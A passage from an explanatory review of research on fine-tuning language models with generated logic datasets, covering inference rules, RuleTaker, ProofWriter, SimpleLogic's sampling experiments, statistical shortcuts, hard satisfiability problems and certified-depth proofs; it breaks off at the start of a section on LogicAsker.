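# Fine-tuning language models on formal logic rules: the datasets, what transfers, and whether models learn to reason

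## Logic rules, fine-tuning and the levels of transfer

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text, and it acquires most of its abilities from large collections of human writing. Since 2020, researchers have also trained language models on logic problems generated by a program, each with a few facts, a few rules, and a question whose answer follows from them. They hope that practice with rules such as modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B") will improve a model's reasoning on other kinds of problems. A logic corpus is a set of these problems with labels or proofs that the program computes. The program can easily generate a corpus of any size, and the answers are correct by construction, which is seldom true of text from the web.

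Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude completed the first computer-checked proof of the theorem in September 2026, after 11 days of work. In November, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported that a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. Language models can therefore carry out long deductions, but it is still unclear how much logic data contributes to training them. Most studies of this question use open models (ones that anyone can download) with 70 billion parameters or fewer.

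### One argument and the rules behind it

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LogicAsker*, give a short example. Either it is raining or Tom will play football. If it rains, the floor will be wet. The floor is dry. Therefore Tom will play football. Written out as a proof, the argument has three premises and two steps:

1. It is raining or Tom will play football. (Premise)
2. If it rains, the floor will be wet. (Premise)
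3. The floor is not wet. (Premise)
4. It is not raining. (From 2 and 3, by modus tollens: from "if A then B" and "not B", conclude "not A")
5. Tom will play football. (From 1 and 4, by disjunctive syllogism: from "A or B" and "not A", conclude "B")

Modus tollens and disjunctive syllogism are inference rules, which are patterns for validly drawing a conclusion from premises, regardless of their content. This problem has a proof depth of two, meaning that the longest path from the given facts to the conclusion has two inference steps.

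The argument is valid because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. The premises don't have to be true, so the argument would be valid even if Tom loathed football. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, contemporary accounts also take the relation between premises and conclusion to be formal, meaning that it depends on the structure of the sentences and not on their subject. The first premise could be "Either it is blicking or Tom will dax", and the argument would still be valid if the other sentences changed to match. The football argument depends on the meaning of a word only in the move from "dry" to "not wet", which a generator can avoid by forming the negation from the same word.

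Propositional logic treats each simple sentence as a unit and studies how "and", "or", "not" and "if" combine these units. Its truth tables provide a mechanical test of validity. The football argument has three simple sentences, so there are eight ways to make them true or false. Only one makes all three premises true (no rain, no wet floor, football), and it also makes the conclusion true, so the argument is valid. Each additional simple sentence doubles the number of rows in the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Logic* includes an argument with six simple sentences whose table would need 64 rows and 1,408 entries, while a proof by rules takes 18 lines.

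Predicate logic represents the individuals and properties within a sentence, and adds "for all" and "there is". Suppose the second premise were "On every day when it rains, the floor is wet", and the floor was dry on Monday. Before applying modus tollens, we would need another rule, universal instantiation, to derive "If it rained on Monday, the floor was wet on Monday". Logicians have proved that standard systems of this kind are sound, meaning that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete, meaning that every valid argument has a deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* explains both properties. Soundness lets a program label a problem without a human checking it.

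Unlike inference rules, which draw something new from a sentence, equivalence laws restate it. They work in both directions, and on parts of a sentence as well as the whole. "If it rains, the floor is wet" is equivalent to "if the floor is not wet, it is not raining". "It is raining or Tom will play football" is equivalent to "if it is not raining, Tom will play football". Given that the floor is not wet, two uses of modus ponens on the rewritten premises show that Tom will play football, without modus tollens or disjunctive syllogism. A model that had mastered "if" should reach that conclusion from either version of the premises.

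Fallacies are patterns that resemble inference rules but are invalid. "If it rains, the floor is wet; the floor is wet; so it is raining" affirms the consequent. "If it rains, the floor is wet; it is not raining; so the floor is dry" denies the antecedent. Both fail because someone could have mopped the floor. Given "Either it is raining or Tom will play football" and "It is raining", it follows that Tom will not play only if "or" excludes both being true. Logic textbooks normally let "or" include that case, which makes the inference a fallacy, although many English speakers hear "either ... or" as excluding it. Anyone who builds a logic corpus has to settle such readings in advance, so part of what a model learns from it may be the builder's choice of convention.

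A model can also answer the football question correctly without any inference. Dry ground and football go together in ordinary writing, as Wan and colleagues point out, so "Tom will play football" is a likely continuation of "the floor is dry". Changing only the second premise, to "if it does not rain, the floor will be dry", shows whether the model is guessing this way. Nothing now follows about Tom, because it could be raining while the floor stays dry for some other reason, but a model that relies on word association will still say that he plays.

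### How researchers train the models

Supervised fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further to reproduce given answers or worked solutions. It adjusts the model's parameters to make each next word in the given text more probable. The model can therefore learn any regularity that helps predict the answer, whether it is a rule of logic or an accidental pattern in how the problems were generated.

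Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning, so small research groups can fine-tune large models. It freezes the model's original weight matrices and trains a small correction to each chosen matrix, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million or so in the full matrix. This restriction also limits how much training can change the weights, so full fine-tuning may still work on data that gave a weak result with LoRA.

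A reasoning trace is the written steps that a model produces, or trains on, before the final answer. For the football problem, the trace might be "The floor is not wet, so it is not raining, so Tom plays." A generator can turn its own proofs into traces, or researchers can collect traces from a stronger model. Testers can also inspect traces. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) warns that correct answers may come from guesswork, so its evaluation framework, FineLogic, checks whether the individual steps are correct.

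In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more probable. Logic corpora suit this method because the program already has the answers. However, the usual reward ignores the reasoning, and a random guess on a true-or-false question earns it half the time. Since training can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes produces, a gain may also be elicitation, in which training makes the model use an ability it already had rather than giving it a new one.

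### Six levels of transfer

Researchers usually check such training with an in-distribution test, which uses new problems from the same generator with the same settings. A high score shows that the model has learned something that predicts the generator's labels, but not what it has learned. Transfer is a gain on problems that differ from the training data in wording, depth, rules, task format or subject. Six kinds of difference matter for logic training, ordered here roughly from nearest to the training data to farthest, though a model can pass a test of a later kind and fail a test of an earlier one.

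The mildest change to a problem is to use new words. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) presents ScaleLogic, a generator that fills sentence templates with random names and invented predicate words. Invented words don't appear in ordinary text, so a model that succeeds on them cannot be relying on learned associations between words, such as the link between dry floors and football. It may still rely on how the problem is laid out, such as where the relevant rule usually appears.

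Tests on deeper proofs show whether a model trained on, say, three-step problems can solve six-step ones. Success suggests that it can repeat a step more often than its training data required. This means more when the model has to choose between several rules at each step, since a proof with only one applicable rule at a time involves no search. ScaleLogic builds each problem backwards from several candidate conclusions, adding premises until each proof has the chosen depth. It then keeps one proof intact and corrupts a single starting fact or rule in each of the others, so the false candidates look very much like the true one. It also adds distractors, which are rules that do not help to prove any of the candidates. Failure on deeper proofs is hard to interpret, because a model that applies the right rule with 95 per cent reliability at each step would complete only about 60 per cent of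 ten-step proofs, if its errors are independent.

Testing transfer to unseen rules requires patterns that the fine-tuning data left out. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) trains a model on 1,500 problems made from "if-then" rules and tests it on four logically equivalent rewrites. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) goes further from the training data. It tests its trained model, PROOF-R1, on FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, and separately scores the steps that use seven families of quantifier rules missing from training. On those steps, its two checker-based scores rose from 63.2 to 86.2 and from 34.9 to 63.1. These gains are large, but the base model already handled many of the steps, presumably because its pretraining text contains plenty of reasoning with "all" and "some". "Unseen" in such studies means unseen during fine-tuning, so success shows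 that the training carried over to other rules, but not that the model learned those rules from scratch.

Sampling the same problems in a different way can be the harshest of the six tests, even though it changes neither the language nor the logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argued in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that a model that has learned to reason should solve problems from any sampling method, because the correct procedure does not depend on how a problem was generated. A model may instead use statistical shortcuts that do depend on the sampling method. For example, an extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "true", and a model can exploit that tendency without making any inferences. A model that still succeeds when the sampling method changes was not relying on the regularities that changed.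 It may still rely on others, and Zhang and colleagues thought there were too many to remove them all from a dataset.

Logic tests in ordinary language measure whether training transfers beyond generated text. The survey by Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separates expert-written sets such as FOLIO from sets based on examinations, including LogiQA (the Chinese civil service exam), ReClor (the GMAT, for business schools) and AR-LSAT (the LSAT, for law schools). Gains on these tests matter more in practice than gains on generated problems, but they are harder to explain. One question in the survey asks for the flaw in a study of astrology whose volunteers had all agreed to appear on television. The answer depends on knowing that shy people rarely volunteer, which no inference rule supplies. A better score could therefore reflect better deduction,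 more careful reading or more familiarity with the answer format. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) reports that Qwen 3-1.7B, a small open model, gained 10.2 points on FOLIO after fine-tuning on generated problems, but those problems combined logic with arithmetic, so the gain may not come from the logic alone.

Mathematics and code are the farthest from the training data, so a gain there would come closest to what the first researchers hoped for. In *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026), adding generated logic puzzles to mathematics training raised scores on AIME, an American school competition, and Math500, another set of mathematics problems, by 3.0 to 3.7 points on average. Adding puzzles from ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract pattern problems, to the same mixture was associated with losses of 3.9 to 5.0 points on AIME. So the benefit depended on the kind of reasoning data added. But it may have come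 from the habit of writing out steps, which logic puzzles encourage, rather than from the inference rules in the puzzles. Testing this requires a comparison with data that has the same format and length but no valid logic.

### How large a gain has to be

Many of the reported gains are a few points, and a test with other questions would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much. For a model that answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, it is

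SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a model that scores 65.5 per cent on 5,000 mathematics questions. The standard error is √(0.655 × 0.345 / 5,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval (1.96 standard errors either side) is 64.2 to 66.8 per cent. Four times as many questions would halve the interval's width. Fine-tuning studies usually test the model on the same questions before and after training. For such comparisons, Miller recommends computing the standard error from the difference in score on each question. This is normally smaller than the error from treating the two scores as unrelated. Neither method accounts for variation between training runs.

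The standard error formula understates uncertainty on short tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that it gives a standard error of zero when a model answers every question correctly, however few questions there are. They recommend other intervals, such as Wilson's, for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They list AIME at 15 problems, which makes each problem worth 6.7 percentage points. Repeated attempts at the same problems reduce the noise in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

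## The first models trained on English rules, and the shortcuts they learned (2020 to 2022)

Computers have long been able to reason from rules, but only after someone translates the rules into formal logic, which is often the hard part. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) tested whether a language model could draw conclusions directly from rules in English. They trained models on RuleTaker, a logic dataset built for the purpose, and the models reached 99 per cent accuracy on new problems. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues reached similar scores with a similar model, but its accuracy fell sharply on problems sampled by a different method.

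### How RuleTaker makes a problem

RuleTaker's generator works in logic first and adds the English last. It draws up to 16 facts and 9 rules at random, and a reasoning program derives everything that follows from them. The generator then picks statements to ask about and puts everything into English with templates. Clark and colleagues give this example:

- Facts: Alan is blue, rough and young. Bob is big and round. Charlie is big, blue and green. Dave is green and rough.
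- Rule 1: Big people are rough.
- Rule 2: If someone is young and round then they are kind.
- Rule 3: If someone is round and big then they are blue.
- Rule 4: All rough people are green.

The program determines whether Bob is green by forward chaining. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. In the first round, rule 1 makes Bob and Charlie rough, rule 3 makes Bob blue, and rule 4 makes Alan green. Rule 2 doesn't apply, because nobody is both young and round. In the second round, rule 4 makes Bob green, because he is now rough. A third round adds nothing, so the program stops. "Bob is green" is therefore true, with a proof depth of two.

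RuleTaker uses the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement the program cannot prove as false. If the program cannot prove "Bob is kind", it labels that statement false, and a rule with the condition "Bob is not kind" treats that condition as met. Every question therefore has a definite answer, but the answer can differ from an ordinary reader's. For example, given only "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", a model that follows this convention will conclude that the car is not working, because nothing proves that it has gas.

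Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum proof depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. At depth 0 the answer is already among the facts. Half of the answers are true and half false, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Their main model, RoBERTa-large, has about 355 million parameters. It reads the facts, rules and question together and, without writing any intermediate steps, outputs a single number whose sign gives the answer.

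### What the RuleTaker models could do

The model trained on depths up to 3 scored 99.3 per cent on its in-distribution test. It also scored 98.8 per cent on questions of depth 4 and 97.6 per cent on questions of depth 5. The scores at these unseen depths were the most encouraging result, because a model that had only memorised three-step patterns should have failed there.

Training on shallower proofs gave much worse results. The model trained on proofs up to depth 2 scored 71.1 per cent at depth 3 and 37.2 per cent at depth 5. The model trained only on depth 0 scored 11.2 per cent at depth 5, far below chance. Most of the deep questions have the answer "true", and this model had learned to call everything false unless the text stated it. It had trained only on lookup questions, which this policy always answers correctly.

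Clark and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers depended on the right sentences. They took 5,904 true questions from rulebases without negation and deleted each sentence of the rulebase in turn. If every proof uses the deleted sentence, the answer should change to false. Among questions the model had originally answered correctly, it changed its answer in 81 per cent of these cases and kept answering "true" in the other 19 per cent. The standard test had not revealed this weakness, because the model's accuracy on the same kind of problem was 99.4 per cent. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the answer stayed the same more than 99 per cent of the time.

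The next tests used rulebases that people had written. One was a classic puzzle about which birds can fly, and the models trained on any inference solved it almost perfectly. The others described electrical circuits of increasing complexity. The model trained on all depths up to 5 scored between 91.8 and 98.3 per cent on three of these, but 76.7 per cent on the fourth and largest. A model trained only up to depth 1 scored 97.5 per cent on the same rulebase. Nearly all the failures were on questions about the conclusion of a rule whose conditions did not hold, which the generator had rarely produced. Clark and colleagues called this a blind spot, and warned that a varied training set can still leave others.

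Natural wording was harder for the models. Crowdworkers paraphrased the facts and rules, producing sentences such as "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue." Without training on paraphrases, the best model scored 66.6 per cent overall, with 85.8 per cent at depth 0 and 25.4 per cent at depth 4. A model also trained on paraphrases scored 98.8 per cent on new ones. The researchers also replaced each word throughout the data with a random one, which kept the logic but removed the English meaning. RoBERTa trained on this version answered 83.3 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 99.3 per cent with the original wording. The model was therefore relying on its knowledge of English to learn the task, although the task does not formally require it.

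Clark and colleagues concluded that the model could reproduce a formal reasoner's outputs when given the same inputs. They did not claim that the model was reasoning, and they left open how it produced those outputs.

### Models that write the proof

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) tried to find out more by having T5-11B, a model with 11 billion parameters, write its proofs. It compared two methods. The all-at-once model writes the answer followed by the whole proof. The iterative model writes one new conclusion, with the rule and facts that produce it. An ordinary program adds that conclusion to the rulebase and runs the model again, until it produces no new conclusions. The program then checks whether the statement in the question is among the conclusions.

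Both methods worked about equally well at the depths the models had trained on. When models trained only up to depth 3 were tested on problems of depth 5, the all-at-once model got 27.4 per cent of proofs and 72.9 per cent of answers right, while the iterative model got 87.8 per cent of proofs and 98.9 per cent of answers right. The iterative method does better because its outer program breaks a deep problem into one-step problems, which the model was trained to solve. Its drawback is that it derives everything it can, whether or not the question needs it.

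Tafjord and colleagues also made an open-world version of the data, in which a statement that cannot be proved or disproved counts as unknown. On this version, the all-at-once model answered 93.7 per cent of depth-5 questions correctly, but only 35.1 per cent of its proofs were right. The model wrote its answer before the proof, so the written proof could not have guided the answer, and a correct answer with a proof attached is weak evidence that the model used the proof.

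In *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020) found that having a model write the proof before the answer helped little on longer problems. They trained small models (2.5 to 3.5 million parameters) from scratch on puzzles about family relations. For example, given that Natasha is Betty's granddaughter, Florence is Gregorio's sister, and Gregorio is Natasha's brother, the model had to work out how Florence is related to Betty. The puzzles did not include the rules of kinship, so the models had to learn those too.

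The training stories had 2, 4 or 6 facts, and solving a story takes one step fewer than its number of facts. When stories were written in simple wording, most of the models could handle 3 or 5 facts, but accuracy fell on stories with 7 to 10, whichever proof format the models had learned. Models that answered without a proof often did better than models that wrote one, partly because most proofs of unfamiliar lengths were invalid. Models answered more accurately with proofs that work backwards from the answer than with proofs that start from the facts, although the backward proofs were harder to write correctly.

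Gontier and colleagues then gave the models the correct proof, which contains the answer, but accuracy still declined as the stories grew longer. They suggest that the models had learned to look for the answer at a particular place in the text, and that its position changed in longer stories. These models were tiny, and might have done better with more pretraining. But the all-at-once version of ProofWriter was thousands of times larger and also failed on longer proofs. ProofWriter did better when it divided the problem into steps that each looked like the training data.

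### SimpleLogic: one kind of problem, sampled in two ways

Zhang and colleagues designed SimpleLogic so that failure could not be blamed on difficult language, missing knowledge or a model that was too small. Every problem follows one fixed template and is about one person, Alice. It mentions between 5 and 30 adjectives from a list of 150. Some are given as facts ("Alice is tender"), and rules connect the others ("If tame and sincere and homely, then elegant"). Each rule has one to three conditions, none of them negated, and a problem has at most four times as many rules as adjectives. The model must decide whether a given adjective applies to Alice, which forward chaining can always determine. Proof depths run from 0 to 6.

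The model was BERT, an earlier relative of RoBERTa. To show that it was large enough, the researchers set its weights by hand so that it carried out forward chaining. The first of its 12 layers stores each rule as a row of slots, up to three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a code for an adjective and a truth value. In every later layer, each condition looks for conclusions with the same code and copies their truth value. The copying is approximate, giving a number from 0.8 to 1 for "true" and from 0 to 0.2 for "false". The layer then adds the three numbers for a rule to get a sum s, and computes the truth value of the conclusion as

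10 × [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)],

where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If all three conditions are true, s is at least 2.4 and the result is exactly 1. If any condition is false, s is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. (Rules with fewer conditions have the empty slots set to "true".) So each layer performs one round of forward chaining, and 12 layers are enough for 10 rounds. The hand-built model solved every SimpleLogic problem. This proves that suitable weights exist, though not that training will find them.

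The researchers then had to choose how to sample problems for training. Picking uniformly from all possible problems is useless, because more than 99.99 per cent of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. They used two other methods:

- Rule-priority sampling first picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, then fills in the facts and rules at random. Forward chaining computes the label afterwards.
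- Label-priority sampling first decides which adjectives will be true and which false. It then adds random facts and rules that agree with those labels, leaving out any rule that would make a false adjective provable.

Either method can produce any problem in the space, so a model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on problems from both. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method, spread evenly over the seven depths, and trained a separate BERT on each set. The table shows both models' percentage accuracy by proof depth.

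| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

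Both models did very well on the kind of data they were trained on. On the other kind, the rule-priority model fell to 57.3 per cent at depth 6, and the label-priority model had already fallen to 53.0 per cent at depth 2. Training on both kinds together did not solve the problem. The combined model scored 95.6 per cent at depth 6 on the mixture, but 55.2 per cent on a slightly altered version of label-priority data in which true statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

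Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason, which is right if learning to reason means learning a procedure that works across the whole problem space. However, the rule-priority model scored 96.0 per cent at depth 3 on label-priority data, so it may have learned something close to forward chaining for short proofs and relied on other cues for long ones. The label-priority model showed no such partial success, failing on many one-step problems.

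### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

The other cues are statistical shortcuts. At least one of them, the number of rules, arises from a property of logic called the monotonicity of entailment, which means that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more are added.

Now suppose that a generator fixes the facts and the question, then draws rules one at a time. Let p(k) be the probability that the answer is "true" after k rules. If it is already true, the next rule cannot change that. If it is not, the next rule completes a proof with some probability c(k). Therefore

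p(k + 1) = p(k) + (1 − p(k)) × c(k).

Since c(k) is never negative, p(k) never falls, and it rises whenever a new rule has some chance of completing a proof. In real datasets the number of adjectives and facts also varies, so the pattern is approximate, though still strong. In the rule-priority data, the answer was "true" for 49.9 per cent of problems with 38 rules and 92.7 per cent of those with 80. A model can exploit this just by judging the problem's length. The number of rules also predicted the label in label-priority and uniformly sampled data, but the curve had a different shape in each, so a model that has learned one curve will misjudge the others.

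Other properties also predict the answer. More facts make "true" more likely, by the same argument, while longer rules make it less likely because every condition has to hold before a rule applies. If each condition held independently half the time, a one-condition rule would apply half the time and a three-condition rule one time in eight. A model can combine such cues, including in many ways that a person looking for them would never think of.

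This derivation does not directly apply to RuleTaker. Many RuleTaker rulebases contain "not", so adding a fact can invalidate a conclusion that depended on that fact being absent. RuleTaker also asks equal numbers of true and false questions about each rulebase, so the number of rules cannot reveal the answer. Its models may have used other cues, but Zhang and colleagues did not test them.

### Removing one shortcut, and the cost of removing several

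To check that BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the rule-priority data so that half the answers were "true" at each number of rules up to 80. They kept the dataset's size and spread of rule counts the same. The original model scored 95.5 per cent at depth 6 on ordinary rule-priority problems but 88.3 per cent on the balanced ones, which suggests the rule count had been helping it. A new model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1 per cent at depth 6 on label-priority problems, up from 57.3.

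Balancing one cue therefore closed about a quarter of the 42.7-point gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to other shortcuts, which is plausible, but they did not test this by removing any others.

They did estimate how much it would cost. Their method was to generate too many problems and discard the surplus. Suppose that a proportion p of the problems with some property have the answer "true", where p is more than half. To keep the same number of these problems but make half of them false, the generator has to produce

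k = 1 / (2(1 − p))

times as many problems as it keeps. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8 per cent were true, which requires about 5.5 times the data. If the average rule length also falls within a narrow range, 97.5 per cent are true, and the factor is 20.0. If the number of rules is 58 as well, 99.1 per cent are true, and it is 55.6. These are minimum costs, since other combinations of values can be even more lopsided. Even the single balancing experiment had needed 5.6 million problems and 20 hours on a 40-core machine, and it left the problems with more than 80 rules unbalanced.

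A generator can create true and false problems that already match, instead of discarding those that don't. ScaleLogic does this by corrupting proofs, which leaves the numbers of facts and rules almost unchanged. This removes the cues that the designer has thought of without generating millions of surplus problems, but cues that nobody has noticed can remain.

### Does the argument apply to models that write out their steps?

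BERT had to answer in a single pass, without writing out steps, and its training used only the final label. The hand-built weights show that a single pass was enough to solve these problems. But with no written steps to check, training rewarded a shortcut that predicted the label as much as it rewarded a proof.

The number of rules helps a model guess whether Bob is green, but it is much less useful to a model trained on written steps, which has to choose the next line of the proof. ProofWriter's results are consistent with this. Its iterative version got 97.0 per cent of answers right on the hand-written bird and circuit problems, compared with 85.5 per cent for the all-at-once version, even though it was trained on shallower problems. But neither Tafjord and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tried changing the sampling method for a model that writes one step at a time, and the failures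 that Gontier and colleagues found show that written steps alone do not guarantee transfer.

The SimpleLogic result is a strong reason to distrust in-distribution accuracy in any model. It is weaker evidence about what larger models can learn when their training also covers the reasoning steps. The result applies partly to models that write out a solution but are rewarded only for a correct final answer, because a shortcut that reaches the right answer still earns the reward.

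### Random problems are usually easy

Sampling also affects how hard the problems are. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) argued that most randomly generated rulebases require only the simplest kind of deduction. They turned to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a set of statements can all be true together. Satisfiability also covers entailment, because a conclusion follows from a rulebase exactly when the rulebase and the conclusion's negation cannot all be true.

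The difficulty of random satisfiability problems depends on the number of statements per variable, where a variable is a simple sentence that can be true or false. Almost every problem is satisfiable when this ratio is low and almost none is when it is high, so one can usually guess the answer from the ratio alone. The hardest problems are in a narrow range in between, where about half are satisfiable. Richardson and Sabharwal took most of their problems from this range and translated them into English, for example as rules about recipes such as "If carrot and not steak then apples."

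They first ran a standard solver on RuleTaker's problems. It almost never had to undo a guess, averaging 0.0 conflicts per problem. They then built hard problems in RuleTaker's own language, with only 5 to 7 variables. A T5 model that scored 97.5 per cent on ordinary RuleTaker problems scored 57.7 per cent on the hard ones, and RoBERTa fell from 98.7 to 59.6 per cent. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 50 per cent.

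These drops resemble the ones in SimpleLogic, but their cause is partly different. Forward chaining solves every SimpleLogic problem, whichever method produced it, while the hard RuleTaker problems can also require reasoning by cases. Suppose that the lion is rough if it is red, and also rough if it is not red. The lion must be rough, but forward chaining cannot derive this without knowing the lion's colour, because it applies a rule only after establishing the rule's condition. A model trained only on forward chaining has not seen this type of inference, so its failure is also a failure to transfer to unseen rules.

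Richardson and Sabharwal found that T5 did better after training on hard problems than on problems from the full range of ratios. They trained it on problems with 10 variables and tested it on problems with 5 to 10. After training on hard problems, it scored 86.4 per cent on hard test problems and 92.4 per cent on easy ones. After training on the full range, it scored 78.7 and 89.7 per cent, as would be expected if easy problems let a model succeed with cues that stop working on hard ones.

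The best model had trained on problems with 5 to 12 variables, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 80.7 per cent with 20 variables to 51.8 per cent with 50. Richardson and Sabharwal concluded that the models were still far from learning a general algorithm for deduction.

### Problems in which every step is necessary

*Certify What You Plant* (Juran, Kachler and Sileo, 2026) addresses another weakness of generated data. Most generators choose a proof of the desired depth and use its premises as the problem. This guarantees that the problem has a proof of that depth, but it may also have a shorter proof, or several proofs that share no steps. The paper's subtitle calls these alternative proofs "shortcuts". They are different from statistical shortcuts, and removing one kind from a dataset doesn't necessarily remove the other.

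Suppose a problem states A, and that A implies B, B implies C, C implies D, D implies E and E implies F. The obvious proof of F uses modus ponens five times. But if the solver may also combine two implications into one (from "A implies B" and "B implies C", conclude "A implies C"), there are 42 proofs, and no step appears in all of them. Juran and colleagues call a step mandatory if every proof contains it. Allowing more inference rules can reduce the number of mandatory steps but never increase it.

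By this measure, ProofWriter's problems are about as deep as their labels suggest, averaging 4.74 mandatory steps at depth 5. Problems labelled depth 5 in FLD×2, a 2024 corpus with a wider range of inference rules, averaged only 2.08. The audit also found that 85 to 90 per cent of the facts in ProofWriter's rulebases are never used.

ProofWriter also has a statistical shortcut. A model that ignores the rulebase, and answers "false" when the question contains a negation and "true" when it does not, would score 94.5 per cent on the questions with a definite answer. A likely cause is the change from a closed to an open world. In the closed-world RuleTaker example, "Bob is green" is true and "Bob is not green" is false, while "Bob is kind" is false and "Bob is not kind" is true, so the word "not" does not help predict the answer. In an open world, the two statements about kindness become unknown,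 and the only statements left with a definite answer are "Bob is green", which is true, and "Bob is not green", which is false.

Juran and colleagues wrote a program called PROOFPLANT to build problems without alternative proofs. It constructs a proof backwards from the conclusion and avoids a list of step combinations that another proof could bypass. For propositional logic, this list began with only six entries. The program then checks each finished problem in full and issues a certificate that separate software can verify. It succeeded in at least 99 per cent of attempts to build problems with 20 to 60 mandatory steps. When the researchers generated 30-step problems in the usual way, only 5 per cent of those in propositional logic needed all 30 steps.

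At its low reasoning setting, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, solved 89 per cent of these problems when they had 1 to 3 mandatory steps, but 10 per cent when they had 13 or more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved all of them. At least some language models can therefore handle long deductions, although the result doesn't show whether logic training is the reason.

The training experiments gave less support to the idea that depth matters. Juran and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on two sets of 3,000 problems whose planned proofs were equally long. In one set nearly every step was mandatory, and in the other at most three were. At first the set with more mandatory steps seemed to produce better transfer, by 11 points on one test. Then the researchers noticed that whether a question was negated predicted its label better in that set than in the other. After they balanced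 negation in both sets, 14 training runs showed no clear difference in accuracy on any of eight tests. The data built to require every step had introduced a new statistical shortcut, which explained most of the apparent benefit.

The mix of problems mattered more. A model trained only on deep problems answered "cannot be determined" on half of the FLD×2 problems that did have an answer. Including short proofs prevented this. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, mixtures of several depths and types of problem transferred better on most tests than FLD×2-style data. For example, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75 per cent with the best mixture and 69 per cent with FLD×2-style data on ModalBench, a test of reasoning about necessity and possibility. The advantage came mainly from the variety of problems. Replacing the proof problems in one mixture with uncertified ones, in the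 same proportions, did not significantly change accuracy on any test.

Most of these experiments trained models to give only the label, as Clark and colleagues had done in 2020. A smaller experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B to write proofs. The model then gave the correct answer and cited sufficient premises on 63 per cent of new problems, compared with 30 per cent after training on ordinary generated problems. The checker did not examine the intermediate steps, and the advantage mostly disappeared on problems from other datasets.

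Juran and colleagues also repeated a version of the deletion test from RuleTaker. They gave label-trained models a problem whose conclusion followed, the same problem without a premise the conclusion depended on, and the same problem with the conclusion negated. No model got all three right in more than about a third of cases. When models failed, they usually still answered that the conclusion followed after the premise was removed.

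## Rule-by-rule testing and fine-tuning with LogicAsker (2022 to 2024)

A low score on RuleTaker or SimpleLogic shows that a model fails at chains of if-then rules, but not how it handles other rules of logic. Wan and colleagues took a more direct approach with LogicAsker. They listed the rules, tested a model on each one, and trained it on those it got wrong. They then tested the trained model on LogiQA, the set of civil service examination questions. They concluded that the training had generalised, but their LogiQA results are too weak to support this.

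### LogicInference, the forerunner

In *LogicInference*, Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2022) built a generator that LogicAsker later drew on. They wrote 19 inference rules, and a program expanded these to 66 by adding versions with "all" and "some". To make a problem, the generator picks a rule and replaces one of its premises with the premises of another rule whose conclusion is that premise. Repeating this gives longer chains. Some questions ask the model to translate an argument into symbols or to list what follows in one step. Others ask whether a conclusion follows, and the model has to write out the chain of inferences.

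Ontañón and colleagues trained T5 models with up to 783 million parameters, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. When the proof came before the answer, the largest pretrained model scored 90.5 per cent on its in-distribution test. It scored 81.4 per cent on rule combinations missing from training, and 45.7 per cent on problems with more than four premises after training on problems with up to four. Putting the answer first made no consistent difference.

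Models had done much better on early versions of the dataset because the variable names and the order of the premises revealed how the generator had built each problem. The names did so because the generator numbered the variables each time it applied a rule. The researchers removed these statistical shortcuts by renaming the variables and shuffling the premises. They also wanted to know whether training on abstract inference would help on real tasks, but left that to future work.

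### From a rule to a question

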